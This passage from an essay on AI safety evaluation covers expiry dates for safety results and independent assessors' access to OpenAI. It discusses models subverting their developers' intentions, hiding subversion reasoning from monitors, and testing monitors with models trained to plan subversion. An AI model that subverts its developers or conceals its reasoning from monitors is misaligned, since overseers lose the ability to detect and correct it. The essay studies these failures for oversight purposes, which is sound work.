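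**Expiry dates** prevent old results and unfinished tests from counting indefinitely. A developer might treat a safety result as valid for six months or until the next major round of training, whichever comes first. A test should also have a date after which not running it counts against the agenda. Suppose sound agendas run their tests on time 90% of the time and unsound ones 60%, perhaps because researchers who expect to fail find reasons to delay. A missed test then lowers the probability that an agenda is sound from 50% to

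0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

The rule should exempt delays that the researchers didn't cause, such as when a company refuses access to its model. A new threshold should apply only to tests that haven't begun.

**Outside judges** have recently gained more access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess with a team of six over four months:

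- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, people would be able to detect it.

Apollo named these claims before starting, and some could clearly fail. A single well-documented attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third. Finding no attempts would be reassuring only if the fourth claim is true, since attempts could go unnoticed if the reasoning behind them is undetectable. Apollo could test the fourth by training some models to plan subversion and measuring how often OpenAI's monitors detect it. It would help to set the required detection rate first.

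The terms partly protect Apollo's independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could keep secret tests and run them on every company's models, but it would need judges and funding that the three companies couldn't withdraw after a bad result.
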